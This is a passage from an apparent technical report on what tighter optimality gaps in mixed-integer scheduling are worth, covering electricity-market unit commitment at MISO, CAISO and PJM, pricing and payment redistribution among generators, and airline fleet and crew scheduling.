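The other common reply is that customers receive the gain as lower prices. If every company in the market saves 0.3 and competition then lowers prices by the same amount, each company's revenue falls to 99.7 and its costs to 96.7. Its profit is still 3, and the customers gain the 0.3.

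Kroger's accounts for the last quarter of its 2025 fiscal year fit this pattern. Cheaper sourcing, lower supply chain costs and smaller losses of stock raised its gross margin (excluding fuel, rent and depreciation), but lower prices and a growing share of low-margin pharmacy sales brought it back to where it had been a year earlier. Over the full year, gross margin rose by 0.14 percentage points apart from the effect of selling a pharmacy business, and higher operating expenses used up about half of that. One company's press release can't establish how much of a saving usually reaches customers, particularly when it combines several causes in one figure.

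The airlines' history is also consistent with savings going to passengers. IATA expects the average real return fare in 2026 to be 26.3% lower than in 2016, and airlines as a group still earn less on their capital than it costs them. Software is only one of many possible reasons for cheaper fares. But if competition regularly forces airlines to pass savings on to passengers, margins will stay thin however efficient the airlines become. The thin margins that make a one percent saving look decisive may therefore be a sign that companies don't keep such savings for long.

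The software is still valuable to companies when they pass the gain on to customers. A company that ignores it while its rivals adopt it has to accept the lower price of 99.7 with its old costs of 97, so its profit falls from 3 to 2.7. If its rivals found another 0.3 every year and passed it on, the company would have no profit left after ten years. A truckload carrier that starts with a profit of 1 would run out of profit in the fourth year.

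## Unit commitment: what a smaller gap saves on the power grid

For the power grid, there is an estimate of what an operator saved by tightening its gap tolerance, which is rarer than the savings from changing planning methods that make up most of this report so far. A 2011 paper on the website of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates America's wholesale electricity markets, estimated that CAISO, which runs most of California's grid, saved about $27 million a year by adopting MIP and another $25 million by then cutting the tolerance.

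An operator gains from a tighter tolerance only if its solver has time to meet it, and electricity markets leave little time.

### From bids to a schedule

A day-ahead market sets the next day's schedule. Power plant owners submit offers that state the price per megawatt-hour, the cost of starting the plant and keeping it on, and limits such as its minimum output. Utilities bid for the power they expect their customers to use. Traders submit virtual bids, which have no plant or customer behind them, to buy or sell power in the day-ahead market and reverse the trade in the next day's real-time market. After bidding closes, the system operator chooses which plants will run, sets their hourly output and the prices, and publishes the results.

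MISO commits about 98% of its resources in this market, according to *On Improving Efficiency of Electricity Market Clearing Software* (Chen, Pan and Holzer, 2019). Its network model has about 45,000 buses, the points where lines, plants and customers connect, and a MIP with every line's limit would take too long to solve. The software therefore starts with a watchlist of about 200 limits for each of 36 hours, for lines that have come close to overloading before. After the solver picks the plants, a separate program checks about 10,000 lines and other network parts, in normal operation and after each of about 1,000 possible failures. If the schedule would overload a line, the software adds that line's limit to the MIP and solves it again.

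Chen and colleagues give the times for one MISO case, which took 5,185 seconds, or 86 minutes.

| Round | Choosing plants (seconds) | Checking the network (seconds) | Limits added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 398 | 1,212 | 211 |
| 2 | 623 | 764 | 10 |
| 3 | 731 | 768 | 5 |
| 4 | 689 | | |

The network check took more than half of the time. A first-round schedule within 0.1% of optimal would still have broken 211 limits, so closing the gap further at that stage would have been wasted effort. In *Factors Impacting Large-scale Security Constrained Unit Commitment Performance*, Gisin, Gu and David (2017) likewise see little value, for their own program, in refining the choice of plants before all the network limits are in place. They work for PowerGEM, which supplies market software to PJM and MISO.

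MISO's staff must also prepare the data and analyse the solution, and its independent monitor may adjust the case. All of this has to fit into the clearing window, the time MISO allows itself to produce the day-ahead results. The window was six hours in 2005, five in 2007 and four from 2009. MISO cut it to three hours in November 2016 to comply with a FERC order. Earlier results give gas-fired plants more time to buy fuel.

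Chen, Savageau and colleagues (2017), in *Experience and Future R&D on Improving MISO DA Market Clearing Software Performance*, compared August to May of 2014–15 with the same months of 2016–17. The average clearing time fell from 3.06 hours to 2.19, and a single pass through the software fell from 82 minutes to 55, while the number of virtual bids rose 38% to about 12,000 an hour. The slowest day in the later period still took 3.64 hours, longer than the new window.

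### Checking the CAISO and PJM figures

CAISO's saving of $25 million a year is about $68,000 a day. The tighter tolerance made the average schedule 0.5% cheaper if CAISO's production costs were $5 billion a year, or 0.25% cheaper if they were $10 billion. A schedule's cost can't exceed the optimum by more than its MIP gap, so CAISO's old gaps must have averaged at least as much as the percentage saved. The saving is therefore believable if the old tolerance was around 0.5% or 1%, and impossible if it was already 0.1%.

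Cutting the tolerance again would save less. At a tolerance of 0.05% and costs of $5 billion, CAISO could still lose at most $2.5 million a year, a tenth of what it gained from the earlier cut.

CAISO has also tracked its MIP gap in dollars. Its *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2013) charts the daily gap from January 2011 to March 2013 on a scale that ends at $100,000. A $100,000 gap every day would total $36.5 million a year, which is a generous upper bound on what finishing every search could have saved. A dollar figure is more useful to a manager than a percentage because it needs no separate estimate of C.

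*Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment* (Eldridge and O'Neill, 2018) puts PJM's saving from its 2004 switch from Lagrangian relaxation to MIP at $90 million a year in production costs. A figure of $100 million a year is also cited for PJM, but it is for a different change of method. Neither figure measures the effect of a tighter tolerance.

The $90 million is plausible. Sioshansi and colleagues measured the losses from Lagrangian relaxation in New England. At the same rates, losses would reach $90 million on a grid that spends between about $5 billion and $17 billion a year, and MISO's costs in 2005–06 fell within that range. The comparison assumes that PJM's old software did about as well as the textbook version in the test, and that its new software lost almost nothing.

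### Perfect Dispatch: comparing with hindsight

PJM also reports a much larger saving from a program called Perfect Dispatch. After each day, the program calculates the cheapest way PJM could have run its plants, given what is known by then about the day, and PJM compares that cost with what it actually spent.

Suppose PJM expects high demand on a hot evening and starts three gas turbines. A storm then cools the region, demand stays low, and the turbines aren't needed. A plan made in hindsight would leave them off, but no solver could have found it the day before, however long it ran, because the forecast was wrong.

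Write A for the actual cost, H for the cost of the plan made in hindsight, and V for what the best plan that PJM could have made with the information it had would have cost on the day. Then

A − H = (A − V) + (V − H)

The second bracket is the added cost of not knowing the future. The first bracket includes the solver's true optimality gap and the effect of anything operators did by hand, such as keeping an extra plant on to be safe. The comparison with hindsight gives only the sum of the two brackets, so the shortfall could be large even if the solver were perfect.

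According to Gisin and colleagues, PJM estimated that its Perfect Dispatch program saved over $1.3 billion from 2008 to 2017. That is roughly $145 million a year, more than PJM gained by replacing Lagrangian relaxation. The total measures progress toward the plan made in hindsight, so it also includes savings from better forecasts and better decisions by operators. The savings are measured against a baseline, presumably PJM's performance when the program started, so a poor first year would make every later year look good. PowerGEM supplies the software for Perfect Dispatch and has an interest in a high estimate.

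Perfect Dispatch is still useful for finding waste that the MIP gap doesn't measure. If a hindsight plan is 2% cheaper, an operator has reason to look for savings outside the model, even when the MIP gap is only 0.1%.

### What a 0.1% gap is worth at MISO

MISO's production software stops when its MIP gap reaches 0.1%. The previous estimate of MISO's production costs, $14.5 billion a year, turns this into dollars:

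0.1% × $14.5 billion = $14.5 million a year, or about $40,000 a day

Fuel prices and MISO's territory have changed since 2005–06, but the conversion is easy to update, since each $1 billion of production costs adds $1 million to the gap's maximum value. At $20 billion a year, the gap would be worth at most $20 million. Using an operator's total billings instead of production costs would overstate the gap's value, because billings also include what plants earn above their costs.

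The $14.5 million is an upper limit. If the average true gap were 0.03%, MISO would lose about $4 million a year by stopping early. Even the upper limit is less than half of the $34 million a year that MISO expected from modelling combined-cycle plants better, although MISO made that forecast before it put the new model into use.

MISO's model has other known errors. Chen and Harrison (2018) report in *MISO R&D on Improving Market Clearing Software for Future Market Enhancements* that MISO allows an 8% tolerance when judging whether resources follow instructions, partly because it doesn't model them accurately. The independent monitor has recommended a tighter band. The 8% can't be compared directly with the 0.1% gap, because deviations in output don't translate directly into cost and some cancel out. But a plant that can miss its schedule by several percent may easily change the day's cost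 by more than the solver's remaining gap.

### The long tail

The last part of the gap takes the most time to close, which is why MISO doesn't set the tolerance to 0.01%. In tests with Gurobi, Chen and colleagues found in 2017 that they could reach a 1% gap faster, but that a "long tail" remained when they tried to reduce the gap further.

Some of the final reduction in the gap probably comes from a tighter bound rather than a cheaper schedule, and so saves no money. Chen and Harrison judged the solver's bound good enough to reach a gap of 0.5%, but thought it needed improvement for the solver to reach 0.1% sooner.

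In *Observations on the Optimality Tolerance in the CAISO 33% RPS Model* (2011), Yao, Meyers and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory measured how much more computing time a tighter tolerance required. They used a planning model built to estimate what it would cost California to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources by 2020. The model covered more than 2,000 generators across the western grid and had over 34,000 whole-number variables. The designers of the California study had set the tolerance at 0.05%, with a limit of 8,000 seconds for each simulated day. The Livermore researchers ran five representative months at three tolerances, six to ten times each.

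| Gap tolerance | Hours to run one month | Average MIP gap reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 41.3 | 0.16% |
| 0.5% | 7.8 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 7.4 | 0.31% |

At the strictest setting, many of the daily runs hit the time limit, so the average gap was three times the tolerance. The extra 33.5 hours reduced the gap by only 0.03 percentage points, which saves at most $300,000 a year for each $1 billion of costs. At the two looser settings, every run finished in time and usually ended well below its tolerance.

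The plans at the 0.05% and 0.5% tolerances were also very similar. Across 44 generators in the San Francisco Bay Area, the correlation between output under the two plans was 0.986, although the output of a few generators differed noticeably. Sioshansi and colleagues point out that individual plants can still earn very different amounts under plans that cost almost the same.

Yao and colleagues recommended a 0.5% tolerance for studies of this kind, partly because nobody knew what demand would be in 2020. They guessed that the 0.05% tolerance might have come from CAISO's daily operations, where the data are much more certain. Their result doesn't carry over directly to a daily market, because a planning study loses no money when its plan is slightly too expensive. But it does show that an operator may gain little from a tighter tolerance without more computing time.

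Time limits matter most on difficult days. Suppose MISO's solver reaches a 0.1% gap on most days, but runs out of time at 0.5% on 36 days a year. MISO spends about $40 million a day on production, so the extra 0.4% is worth up to $160,000 on each of those days, or $5.8 million over the year. Those days are about a tenth of the year, but they would raise the $14.5 million ceiling by 40%. Faster software can recover that money without changing the tolerance.

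### HIPPO: many solvers at once

MISO and its partners have tried to shorten the tail with more computers. Their project, High-Performance Power Grid Optimization (HIPPO), aimed to run the day-ahead software ten times faster. The partners were Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Gurobi, the software supplier GE and several universities. ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk research, provided part of the money.

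HIPPO runs several methods on the same problem at once. A master program collects the cheapest plan and the highest bound found by any of them, and stops them all when the two are close enough or time runs out. For example, one computer may have a plan that costs 100 but no good bound, while another has a bound of 99.9 but only a poor plan. Neither would stop on its own, but together they have a MIP gap of 0.1%.

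Several of the methods look only for cheap plans. One solves the relaxation and uses the result to fix many of the yes/no choices. For example, if the relaxation has a plant fully on in some hour, the method may assume that the plant is on. This leaves the solver a much smaller problem, but a wrong choice can exclude the best plan, so the method gives no valid bound. A full branch and bound runs alongside it to supply one.

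Another method, called polishing, repairs an old schedule to fit the new day. It then leaves most plants as they are, drops the line limits that are unlikely to matter, and optimizes the rest. Chen and colleagues tested an early version in 2017 on a case with 1,134 generators. The full solver was still working on the relaxation after 200 seconds, and reached a gap of 0.23% after 1,200 seconds. They polished seven different starting schedules, which cost 10% to 18% more than the full solver's bound. After 200 seconds, five were within 0.3% to 2.4% of the bound, and the other two were still almost 9% above it. It would therefore make sense to polish several old schedules at once, which is easy with many computers.

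The team also tried methods that split the problem into parts and coordinate them, as Lagrangian relaxation does. One solved its parts in seconds but had difficulty reaching a gap of 0.1%. None had a significant advantage over Gurobi's standard solver on MISO's cases.

The largest improvement came from the network check. MISO's production software needs about 10 minutes or more for each check, while HIPPO can do one in seconds once it has prepared the data. HIPPO can check every new plan as soon as the solver finds it, and add any broken limits to the problem while the search continues. In the case that took the production software 5,185 seconds, HIPPO's first check found 261 broken limits in 19 seconds, and the whole run finished in 798 seconds.

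The 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues compares HIPPO with the production software at the same 0.1% tolerance. HIPPO was 2.63 times as fast at choosing the plants alone in the median case, and usually more than five times as fast in cases that had taken over 2,000 seconds. With the network check included, the median speed-up was nine times and the range was 2.7 to 20. Some of the speed-up comes from hardware, since the test of plant choices used 29 computers. The prototype was not in production, and the team thought the industry might not move to such machines immediately.

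Both programs stopped at a 0.1% gap, so HIPPO's schedules are not necessarily cheaper. The speed-up saves money only if the operator uses the extra time, for example to reach the tolerance on days when it would otherwise have failed. If MISO used the time to cut the tolerance to 0.01%, it could save at most another $13 million a year on costs of $14.5 billion, minus the cost of the computers.

### Spending the time on a better model

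The saved time may be worth more if the operator uses it to make the model more accurate. A combined-cycle plant with two gas turbines and one steam turbine can run the steam turbine with one gas turbine or with both, and each combination has its own costs and limits. An accurate model needs a yes/no choice for each combination in each hour, and rules for switching between combinations. When MISO studied this change, it had about 40 groups of such plants and expected the extra choices to slow the solver.

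MISO's researchers reduced the slowdown by rewriting the rules to exclude more fractional plans, as cutting planes do. According to Chen and Harrison, the new formulation cut solving time by about 30% for the existing production MIP and by 66% for a prototype with detailed combined-cycle plants. In a test of a future grid with 96 groups and 351 combinations, the detailed model added about 13% to the solving time, which MISO considered acceptable.

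An operator can use the same minutes of computing time either to reach a smaller gap or to solve a more accurate model, and by MISO's estimates the more accurate model saves more. A smaller gap might save more for an operator with few combined-cycle plants or a gap of 1%. Operators can check by solving a sample of past days twice, once with a longer time limit and once with the more accurate model, and comparing the costs.

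Market rules add to solving time too. Gisin and colleagues reran five of PJM's day-ahead cases, removing one feature at a time. The slowest day of 2016 took 61 minutes to solve, but just over 5 minutes without a type of virtual bid that trades on the price difference between two places. Removing those bids made no difference on another day and slowed the run on a third. Their program, from PowerGEM, uses its own search methods instead of a commercial MIP solver, so the times may not apply to MISO. Still, a rule that lets traders place thousands of bids may add far more solving time than a tighter tolerance does.

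### Faster methods that give up accuracy

A more drastic way to save time is to skip branch and bound. Work from 2025 and 2026 includes relax-and-round, which solves the relaxation once, rounds each fractional choice to on or off, and repairs any rules the rounding broke.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. A grid needs 150 megawatts for one hour and has three plants.

| Plant | Capacity (megawatts) | Cost per megawatt-hour | Cost of being on |
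|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | $20 | $0 |
| B | 100 | $30 | $1,000 |
| C | 60 | $45 | $200 |

The relaxation runs A at full output and turns B half on, which supplies the missing 50 megawatts for half of the $1,000 and brings the total to $4,000. Rounding B up to fully on gives a feasible plan that costs $4,500. The best plan uses A and C and costs $4,450, but rounding misses it because the relaxation left C off. The rounded plan costs 1.1% more than the best one.

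The relaxation still supplies a lower bound of $4,000, so an operator would know that the rounded plan costs at most $500 more than the optimum, although the actual difference is only $50. Relax-and-round therefore provides a MIP gap but cannot close it.

Deviations of up to 6% have appeared on small test cases. On costs of $14.5 billion, a 6% loss would be $870 million a year, 60 times the most that MISO can lose at its current tolerance. The percentage loss may be much smaller on large grids, because a single wrongly rounded plant is a smaller part of the total. If the example grid were a hundred times larger and the method still rounded only one plant wrongly, the loss would be about 0.01%. But a larger grid also has more plants to round, and rules that link one hour to the next can spread an error through the day. Only tests on cases of realistic size can show which effect is larger.

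For now, relax-and-round is better suited to planning studies that simulate thousands of days, or to producing a first plan for a solver to improve. HIPPO's variable-fixing method is more cautious. It also uses the relaxation to guide its choices, but leaves the uncertain ones to a MIP solver, and another solver provides the bound.

Comparing these methods fairly requires common test cases, which benchmarks such as the unit commitment one from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American power industry's research body, are meant to provide. HIPPO's speed-ups were measured on MISO's own cases, PowerGEM's times on PJM's, and the 6% on much smaller problems. A useful comparison would give each method the same grid, computer and deadline, and record both the cost of its plan and its MIP gap. It would also need repeating from time to time because methods improve. Eldridge and O'Neill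 quote a 1989 EPRI report's description of MIP as "theoretically complicated and computationally cumbersome", but PJM was using MIP 15 years later.

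## How stopping early changes who gets paid in electricity markets

MISO's 0.1% tolerance costs the region at most about $40,000 a day. But the schedule also determines which plants run and what price everyone pays, so two schedules with almost the same total cost can pay individual plants very different amounts. For a single plant, the difference can be worth millions of dollars a year.

Stopping early mattered little when one utility owned all the plants, since a slightly worse schedule only raised its own costs. *Equity and efficiency of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (Johnson, Oren and Svoboda, 1997) examined what would happen if the plants had different owners. Using data from the Californian utility PG&E, it scheduled 17 plants with Lagrangian relaxation and found several schedules that cost nearly the same but gave individual plants very different profits. A companion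 paper, *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets* (Oren, Svoboda and Johnson, 1997), found that profits varied most for plants that often set the market price.

### How the schedule sets the price

An operator normally calculates prices after it has chosen a schedule. The software fixes every yes/no choice at its value in the schedule, which leaves a linear program. The price for each hour is how much the total cost in that program would rise if customers used one more megawatt-hour in that hour.

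The price leaves out the cost of starting a plant, so a plant can lose money by following the schedule. The operator then adds a make-whole payment:

make-whole payment = max(0, the plant's offered costs for the day − its market revenue for the day)

In the three-plant grid from the previous section, the schedule determines which plant supplies the last 50 of the 150 megawatts. Plant A supplies the first 100 at $20 each either way, and the rest come from plant C in the best plan or plant B in the rounded one.

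| | Best plan (A and C) | Rounded plan (A and B) |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost | $4,450 | $4,500 |
| Price per megawatt-hour | $45 | $30 |
| Payments for energy | $6,750 | $4,500 |
| Make-whole payment | $200 to C | $1,000 to B |
| Customers' total bill | $6,950 | $5,500 |
| Plant A's profit | $2,500 | $1,000 |

The rounded plan wastes $50, but customers pay $1,450 less under it, and plant A earns $1,500 less for producing the same power. Because of the make-whole payments, plants B and C break even whether or not they run.

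### Payments inside the tolerance

Sioshansi and colleagues looked for the same effect in their New England test. The eleven Lagrangian plans were 0.53% to 1.82% above the optimum, and each changed the profits of between 109 and 141 of the 276 plants. In one evening hour, all eleven plans set a price more than $45 too high. Make-whole payments reduced the profit differences, but in every plan at least one plant's profit for the day still differed by more than $23,000 from its profit under the optimum.

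Branch and bound came much closer to the optimum. Its first plan cost only $398 (0.005%) too much, but its price for the eleventh hour was $114.95 instead of $59.72. The effect on payments is unclear, because a $55 error on an average hour's demand would shift about $700,000 to the generators, but the paper's profit table shows their total surplus changing by only around $6,000. The example is therefore better evidence that a price can jump than of how much money the jump moves.

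Sioshansi and colleagues also solved a fuller model, with virtual bids, flexible demand and the transmission network. The solver found 38 plans on its way to the optimum. The first was about 1.2% short of the best plan (the paper's column of gaps is labeled as a percentage but lists fractions). One plan was 0.13% short and changed profits by an average of 4 cents per megawatt-hour. A much later plan, only 0.001% short, changed them by 26 cents. Payments reach their optimal values when the solver reaches the optimum, but they don't approach those values steadily.

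Sioshansi and Tignor (2012), in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, scheduled New England for all of 2005 at gap tolerances of 1%, 0.01%, 0.0001% and zero, and found that the errors in generators' earnings from stopping early did not cancel out over the year. One generator earned $8.1 million under the optimal schedules, $7.3 million at the 1% tolerance and $13.9 million at 0.01%. Part of the reason is that a plant the software starts on one day is more likely to be running the next, so one choice affects several days.

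A single hour can also have a large effect on a generator's profit. On September 16 another generator produced almost the same amount of power under two schedules, but earned $234,000 less under the near-optimal one because the price in one afternoon hour was $60 instead of $502. That day accounted for more than half of its loss for the year. The plants with the most variable profits tended to be flexible ones, which often run for only a few hours at peak demand. Sioshansi and Tignor warn that this risk could discourage investors from building them. Their simulation reused one day's offers for the whole year, so it can't show what particular plants earned. It also assumed that customers use the same amount of power at any price. When the simulation let demand respond even slightly to price, the price errors shrank sharply.

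The largest test of this kind uses a grid the size of PJM's. In *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment*, Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs (2018) collected 100 plans for 1,011 generators, all within 0.1% of the optimum, close enough to satisfy MISO's tolerance. The most expensive plan cost $28,324 more than the cheapest, on a total of $29.5 million, but customers' energy payments varied by $7.7 million, from $48.2 million to $55.9 million. The solver found the plans by continuing the same search, so many were nearly identical, and the set may not be typical of all plans within the tolerance.

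### Prices that don't depend on the chosen plan

The spread in payments depends on the pricing rule as well as the solver. In the same test, Eldridge and colleagues also calculated prices from the relaxation. The relaxation is the same whichever plan the operator picks, so these prices don't change either, and the $7.7 million spread in energy payments fell to zero.

In the three-plant example, the relaxation turns plant B half on. Each megawatt-hour from B then costs $30 plus a hundredth of the $1,000 cost of being on, so the price is $40. Plant A earns $2,000 under either plan, and B and C break even after make-whole payments. Customers pay $6,450 under the best plan and $6,500 under the rounded one, so the only remaining difference is the $50 that the rounded plan wastes.

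This rule approximates convex hull pricing, which sets prices to minimize generators' total lost opportunity cost, the extra profit they could have made at those prices by choosing their own schedules. Finding the exact convex hull prices amounts to solving the Lagrangian relaxation of unit commitment.

In *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, Eldridge and colleagues proved a limit on how much money can move when prices are the same for every plan. They define the redistribution as the change in customers' total bill plus the change in each generator's profit, with gains and losses both counted as positive. If P is the cost of the chosen plan, V the cost of the best plan and L the lower bound on cost that the prices imply, then

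redistribution ≤ 2(P − V) + 4(V − L)

The redistribution can't exceed twice the true optimality gap in dollars plus four times the difference between the best plan's cost and the lower bound.

The proof uses the fact that, at fixed prices, the most each generator could earn doesn't depend on the operator's plan. Under any plan, a generator falls short of this maximum by at most its lost opportunity cost. Summed over all generators, these costs are at most P − L for the chosen plan and V − L for the best one. Profits and the customers' bill can therefore each change by at most the sum of these two amounts. Adding the limits on profits and the bill gives the formula.

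For the rounded plan in the example, P is $4,500, V is $4,450 and L is $4,000, so the limit is $1,900. The actual redistribution is $50. Under the standard rule it is $2,950, which can exceed the limit because the limit doesn't apply when prices change with the plan. An operator that doesn't know V can calculate a looser limit from the best bound and the cost of the relaxation.

Eldridge and colleagues compared four pricing rules on 12 versions of a 96-generator test grid and four versions of PJM's grid with about 1,000 generators each. The table gives the average redistribution as a share of production cost.

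| Pricing rule | 96 generators | About 1,000 generators |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: on/off choices fixed | 10.1% | 0.80% |
| Relaxed for running plants only | 25.1% | 0.48% |
| Relaxed for all plants, tight model | 0.12% | 0.01% |
| Relaxed for all plants, loose model | 2.28% | 0.02% |

The tight and loose models allow the same real plans, but the tight one excludes more fractional plans, which raises the lower bound and shrinks the second part of the limit. With the tight model, the actual redistribution never exceeded about a tenth of the limit.

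The 0.80% counts most of the money twice, once for whoever loses it and once for whoever gains it, so roughly 0.4% of production cost changes hands. On MISO's $40 million a day, that would be about $160,000, four times MISO's maximum loss from its 0.1% gap. The comparison is rough because the percentage comes from an older version of PJM's grid.

MISO already uses a form of relaxed pricing, but plants that are off can set the price only in narrow circumstances. Eldridge and colleagues therefore compare MISO's method to the rule in the table's second row, which offers no such guarantee. Computing time is one obstacle to going further, though it may be shrinking. Yu, Guan and Chen (2019), in *An Extended Integral Unit Commitment Formulation and an Iterative Algorithm*, calculated exact convex hull prices for MISO cases within 20 minutes, and MISO allows an hour for its pricing run.

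*Dual first-order methods for efficient computation of convex hull prices* (2025) develops faster algorithms, but *A Framework for Eliminating Paradoxical Orders in European Day-Ahead Electricity Markets* (2026) still describes heavy computation for exact methods on large problems that cover many hours. *Optimal Uniform Pricing for Multi-Interval Dispatch without Make-Whole Uplifts* (2026) proposes raising the price by the same amount at every location until no generator needs a make-whole payment. That method takes the on/off choices as given and leaves out start-up costs, so its prices would still depend on which plan the solver found.

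### Why a generator might bid strategically

A plant owner who knows that the solver's choice is partly arbitrary has a reason to bypass it. American markets allow self-commitment, in which a plant offers its minimum output at no cost, so it is almost certain to run, but gives up make-whole payments.

The 2018 working paper gives an example with 15 plants of 25 megawatts each. Five flexible plants cost $10 per megawatt-hour, five cost $15 but run only at full output, and five flexible plants cost $25. Demand is slightly more than 225 megawatts. The cheapest schedule runs all the $10 plants, four of the $15 plants and a tiny amount from a $25 plant, which sets the price at $25. Each $15 plant that runs makes a $250 profit, and the fifth earns nothing. Any of the $15 plants could be the one left out, so five schedules tie for the lowest cost.

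If all five owners offer their true costs, each has a four in five chance of running and expects to earn $200. An owner who self-commits while the others don't is certain to earn $250. But if all five self-commit, the price falls to $10 and each loses $125. In equilibrium, each owner self-commits with a probability of 83%, so all five do so about 40% of the time, and the grid then spends $2,875 instead of $2,750, raising the average cost by about 1.8%. The working paper gives 1.4%, which doesn't match its own list of costs. Under relaxed pricing, the price is $15 and the five plants break even whether they run or not, so nobody gains by self-committing.

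Byers and Eldridge (2022), in *Auction designs to increase incentive compatibility and reduce self-scheduling in electricity markets*, simulated this behaviour with about 1,000 generators. Each generator usually repeated the bidding strategy that had earned it the most so far and sometimes tried another at random, without knowing its rivals' costs. Under the standard pricing rule, strategic bidding raised total profits by 4.4%. Customers paid more under convex hull pricing when all generators bid truthfully, but more under the standard rule once generators had learned to bid strategically.

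Self-commitment and self-scheduling, in which an owner also fixes a plant's output, together make up about 40% of the energy offers in PJM. Many of these offers are harmless, for example when a plant takes more than a day to start or its owner has already paid for the fuel. Byers and Eldridge say it is unclear how many, if any, are strategic. The evidence that firms exploit side payments is firmer, since JP Morgan's bidding in California led to a $410 million settlement.

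### What a smaller gap is worth to the people being paid

When one near-optimal plan replaces another, most of the change in payments is a transfer between market participants, so it doesn't add to the value of a smaller gap for the grid as a whole. If MISO cut its tolerance from 0.1% to 0.01%, it would save production costs, but individual payments might end up further from their optimal values. A plant owner therefore can't know in advance whether a tighter tolerance would help or hurt.

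Under the standard rule, a schedule is sure to give the optimal payments only if it is exactly optimal and no other schedule is equally good. In the 15-plant example, a perfect solver would still have to choose which owner goes without $250. Relaxed pricing addresses both problems because the price no longer depends on which schedule is chosen. Some redistribution remains, but its limit falls as the gap closes, so a tighter tolerance would also make payments more predictable.

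Relaxed pricing also has drawbacks. In the 2018 test, 43% of generators could have earned at least slightly more under relaxed pricing by departing from the operator's schedule, compared with 13% under the standard rule. The total they could have gained was about a quarter lower under relaxed pricing, however. Operators would have to pay such generators to follow the schedule or penalize them for leaving it. Generators could try to inflate the payments, and penalties might lead them to offer less flexibility.

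The wider benefit of such a pricing rule depends on how much strategic bidding takes place, which nobody has measured well. If strategic bidding raises MISO's production costs by 0.1%, a rule that prevented it would be worth up to $14.5 million a year, as much as closing MISO's entire optimality gap.

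## Airline fleets and crews: savings from better schedules

An airline controls all of its aircraft and crews, so it bears most of the cost of waste in its schedule. This makes the planned savings from a better schedule easier to value than in electricity markets, where a near-optimal schedule can shift profit from one plant owner to another. But delays change the schedule on the day, and a plan with no slack may cost more to fly than one that looked slightly worse in planning.

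### From timetable to rosters

*Airline Crew Scheduling*, a handbook chapter from the early 2000s by Barnhart, Cohn and colleagues, describes the steps of airline planning. The airline first sets a timetable. Fleet assignment gives each flight a type of aircraft, and aircraft routing links flights into a sequence for each aircraft, with stops for maintenance. Crew pairing then builds work trips, called pairings, that last one to several days and start and end at a crew's home base. Finally, rostering assigns named people to the pairings for about a month, allowing for holidays and training.

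Each step takes the earlier results as given, because a model of the whole process would be too large to solve. An airline can therefore solve every step to proven optimality and still not have the best plan overall. Barnhart and colleagues give an example with eight flights. Crews need extra time to change aircraft, so some short connections are legal only if the same aircraft flies both flights. There are two valid aircraft routings, and the cheapest crew plan costs $7 under the first and $5 under the second. If the routing step produces the first, the crew software will find the $7 plan and report a gap of zero.

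U.S. airlines also split crew pairing into two stages. For domestic flights, they typically plan one standard day first, treating every flight that operates at least four days a week as daily. They then repair the pairings that don't work on the days when a flight is missing. The resulting weekly plan may not be the cheapest possible, even if the software solves both stages to optimality.

### Fleet assignment and Delta's Coldstart

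An airline has to turn passengers away if it assigns too small an aircraft to a flight, and it burns extra fuel carrying empty seats if the aircraft is too large. A fleet assignment model has a yes/no choice for each combination of flight and aircraft type. Every flight must get exactly one type, the plan can't use more aircraft than the airline has, and aircraft of each type must leave an airport as often as they arrive.

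In the early 1990s Delta Air Lines flew over 2,500 domestic flights a day with about 450 aircraft from 10 fleets. *Coldstart* (Subramanian et al., 1994) reported that Delta was the first airline to solve a problem of this kind and size to completion, and that the model was expected to save $300 million over three years. That is about $110 per flight, perhaps the fare of one extra passenger. The figure was a forecast, and the baseline must have been Delta's earlier, less complete planning, since nobody had solved the problem at this scale before.

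Fleet assignment can also lose money when the model's objective miscounts revenue. Suppose ten more people want to fly from one city to another through a hub, each paying $300 for the whole trip, but both flights are full. A larger aircraft would cost $2,000 more on each flight. A model that counts the full fare on every flight adds $3,000 of revenue to each, so it assigns larger aircraft to both. The airline then spends $4,000 to earn $3,000, and more solving time would not correct the mistake.

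Barnhart and co-authors developed fleet assignment models that track passengers over their whole journeys, which removes this double counting. To measure the gain fairly, an airline would have to evaluate both the old and new plans with the passenger-based model, because the old model overstates the old plan's revenue.

### Paying crews for more than flying time

American airlines pay pilots mainly by the hour flown, with extra pay for poorly used days. According to Barnhart and colleagues, the pay for a duty, which is one day's work, is typically the largest of three amounts:

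duty pay = max(flying time, a fraction of the time on duty, a guaranteed minimum)

If the fraction is 5/8, a crew that flies 4 hours in a 12-hour duty gets 7.5 hours' pay. A pairing's cost follows a similar rule, based on its duties' pay, the total time away from base and a minimum per duty, and hotels and meals are added to that.

The timetable fixes the total flying time, so planners can reduce only what the airline pays beyond it. The industry calls this excess "pay-and-credit" and usually states it as a percentage of flying time. Flying time is also an easily computed best bound, since no crew plan can cost less. A plan with an excess of 2% is therefore at most about 2% worse than the best plan.

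The measure makes less sense in Europe, where many airlines pay pilots a fixed salary. These airlines usually minimize the cost of duties and hotels, or the number of pairings, instead (Korte and Yorke-Smith, 2025, *An aircraft and schedule integrated approach to crew scheduling*).

### The crew pairing model

Let y_p equal 1 if the airline uses pairing p and 0 if it doesn't, and let c_p be the pairing's cost. The model is

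minimize the sum of c_p × y_p over all legal pairings

so that, for every flight, the y_p of the pairings that contain it add up to 1

The rule that each flight belongs to exactly one chosen pairing is very restrictive. In a seven-flight example from Barnhart and colleagues, five pairings are available, but only one combination of them covers every flight exactly once.

The harder problem is the number of pairings. A domestic hub network with several hundred flights typically has billions, too many to list. Column generation instead starts with a few pairings and adds others only if they could lower the cost. The name comes from the table of constraints, where each pairing is a column.

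A hypothetical airline has to cover three return trips (six flights) from one base, and each trip has 3 hours of flying. A crew may fly any two of the trips in a day but not all three. A crew that flies one trip gets the guaranteed minimum of 5 hours' pay, and a crew that flies two gets 6.

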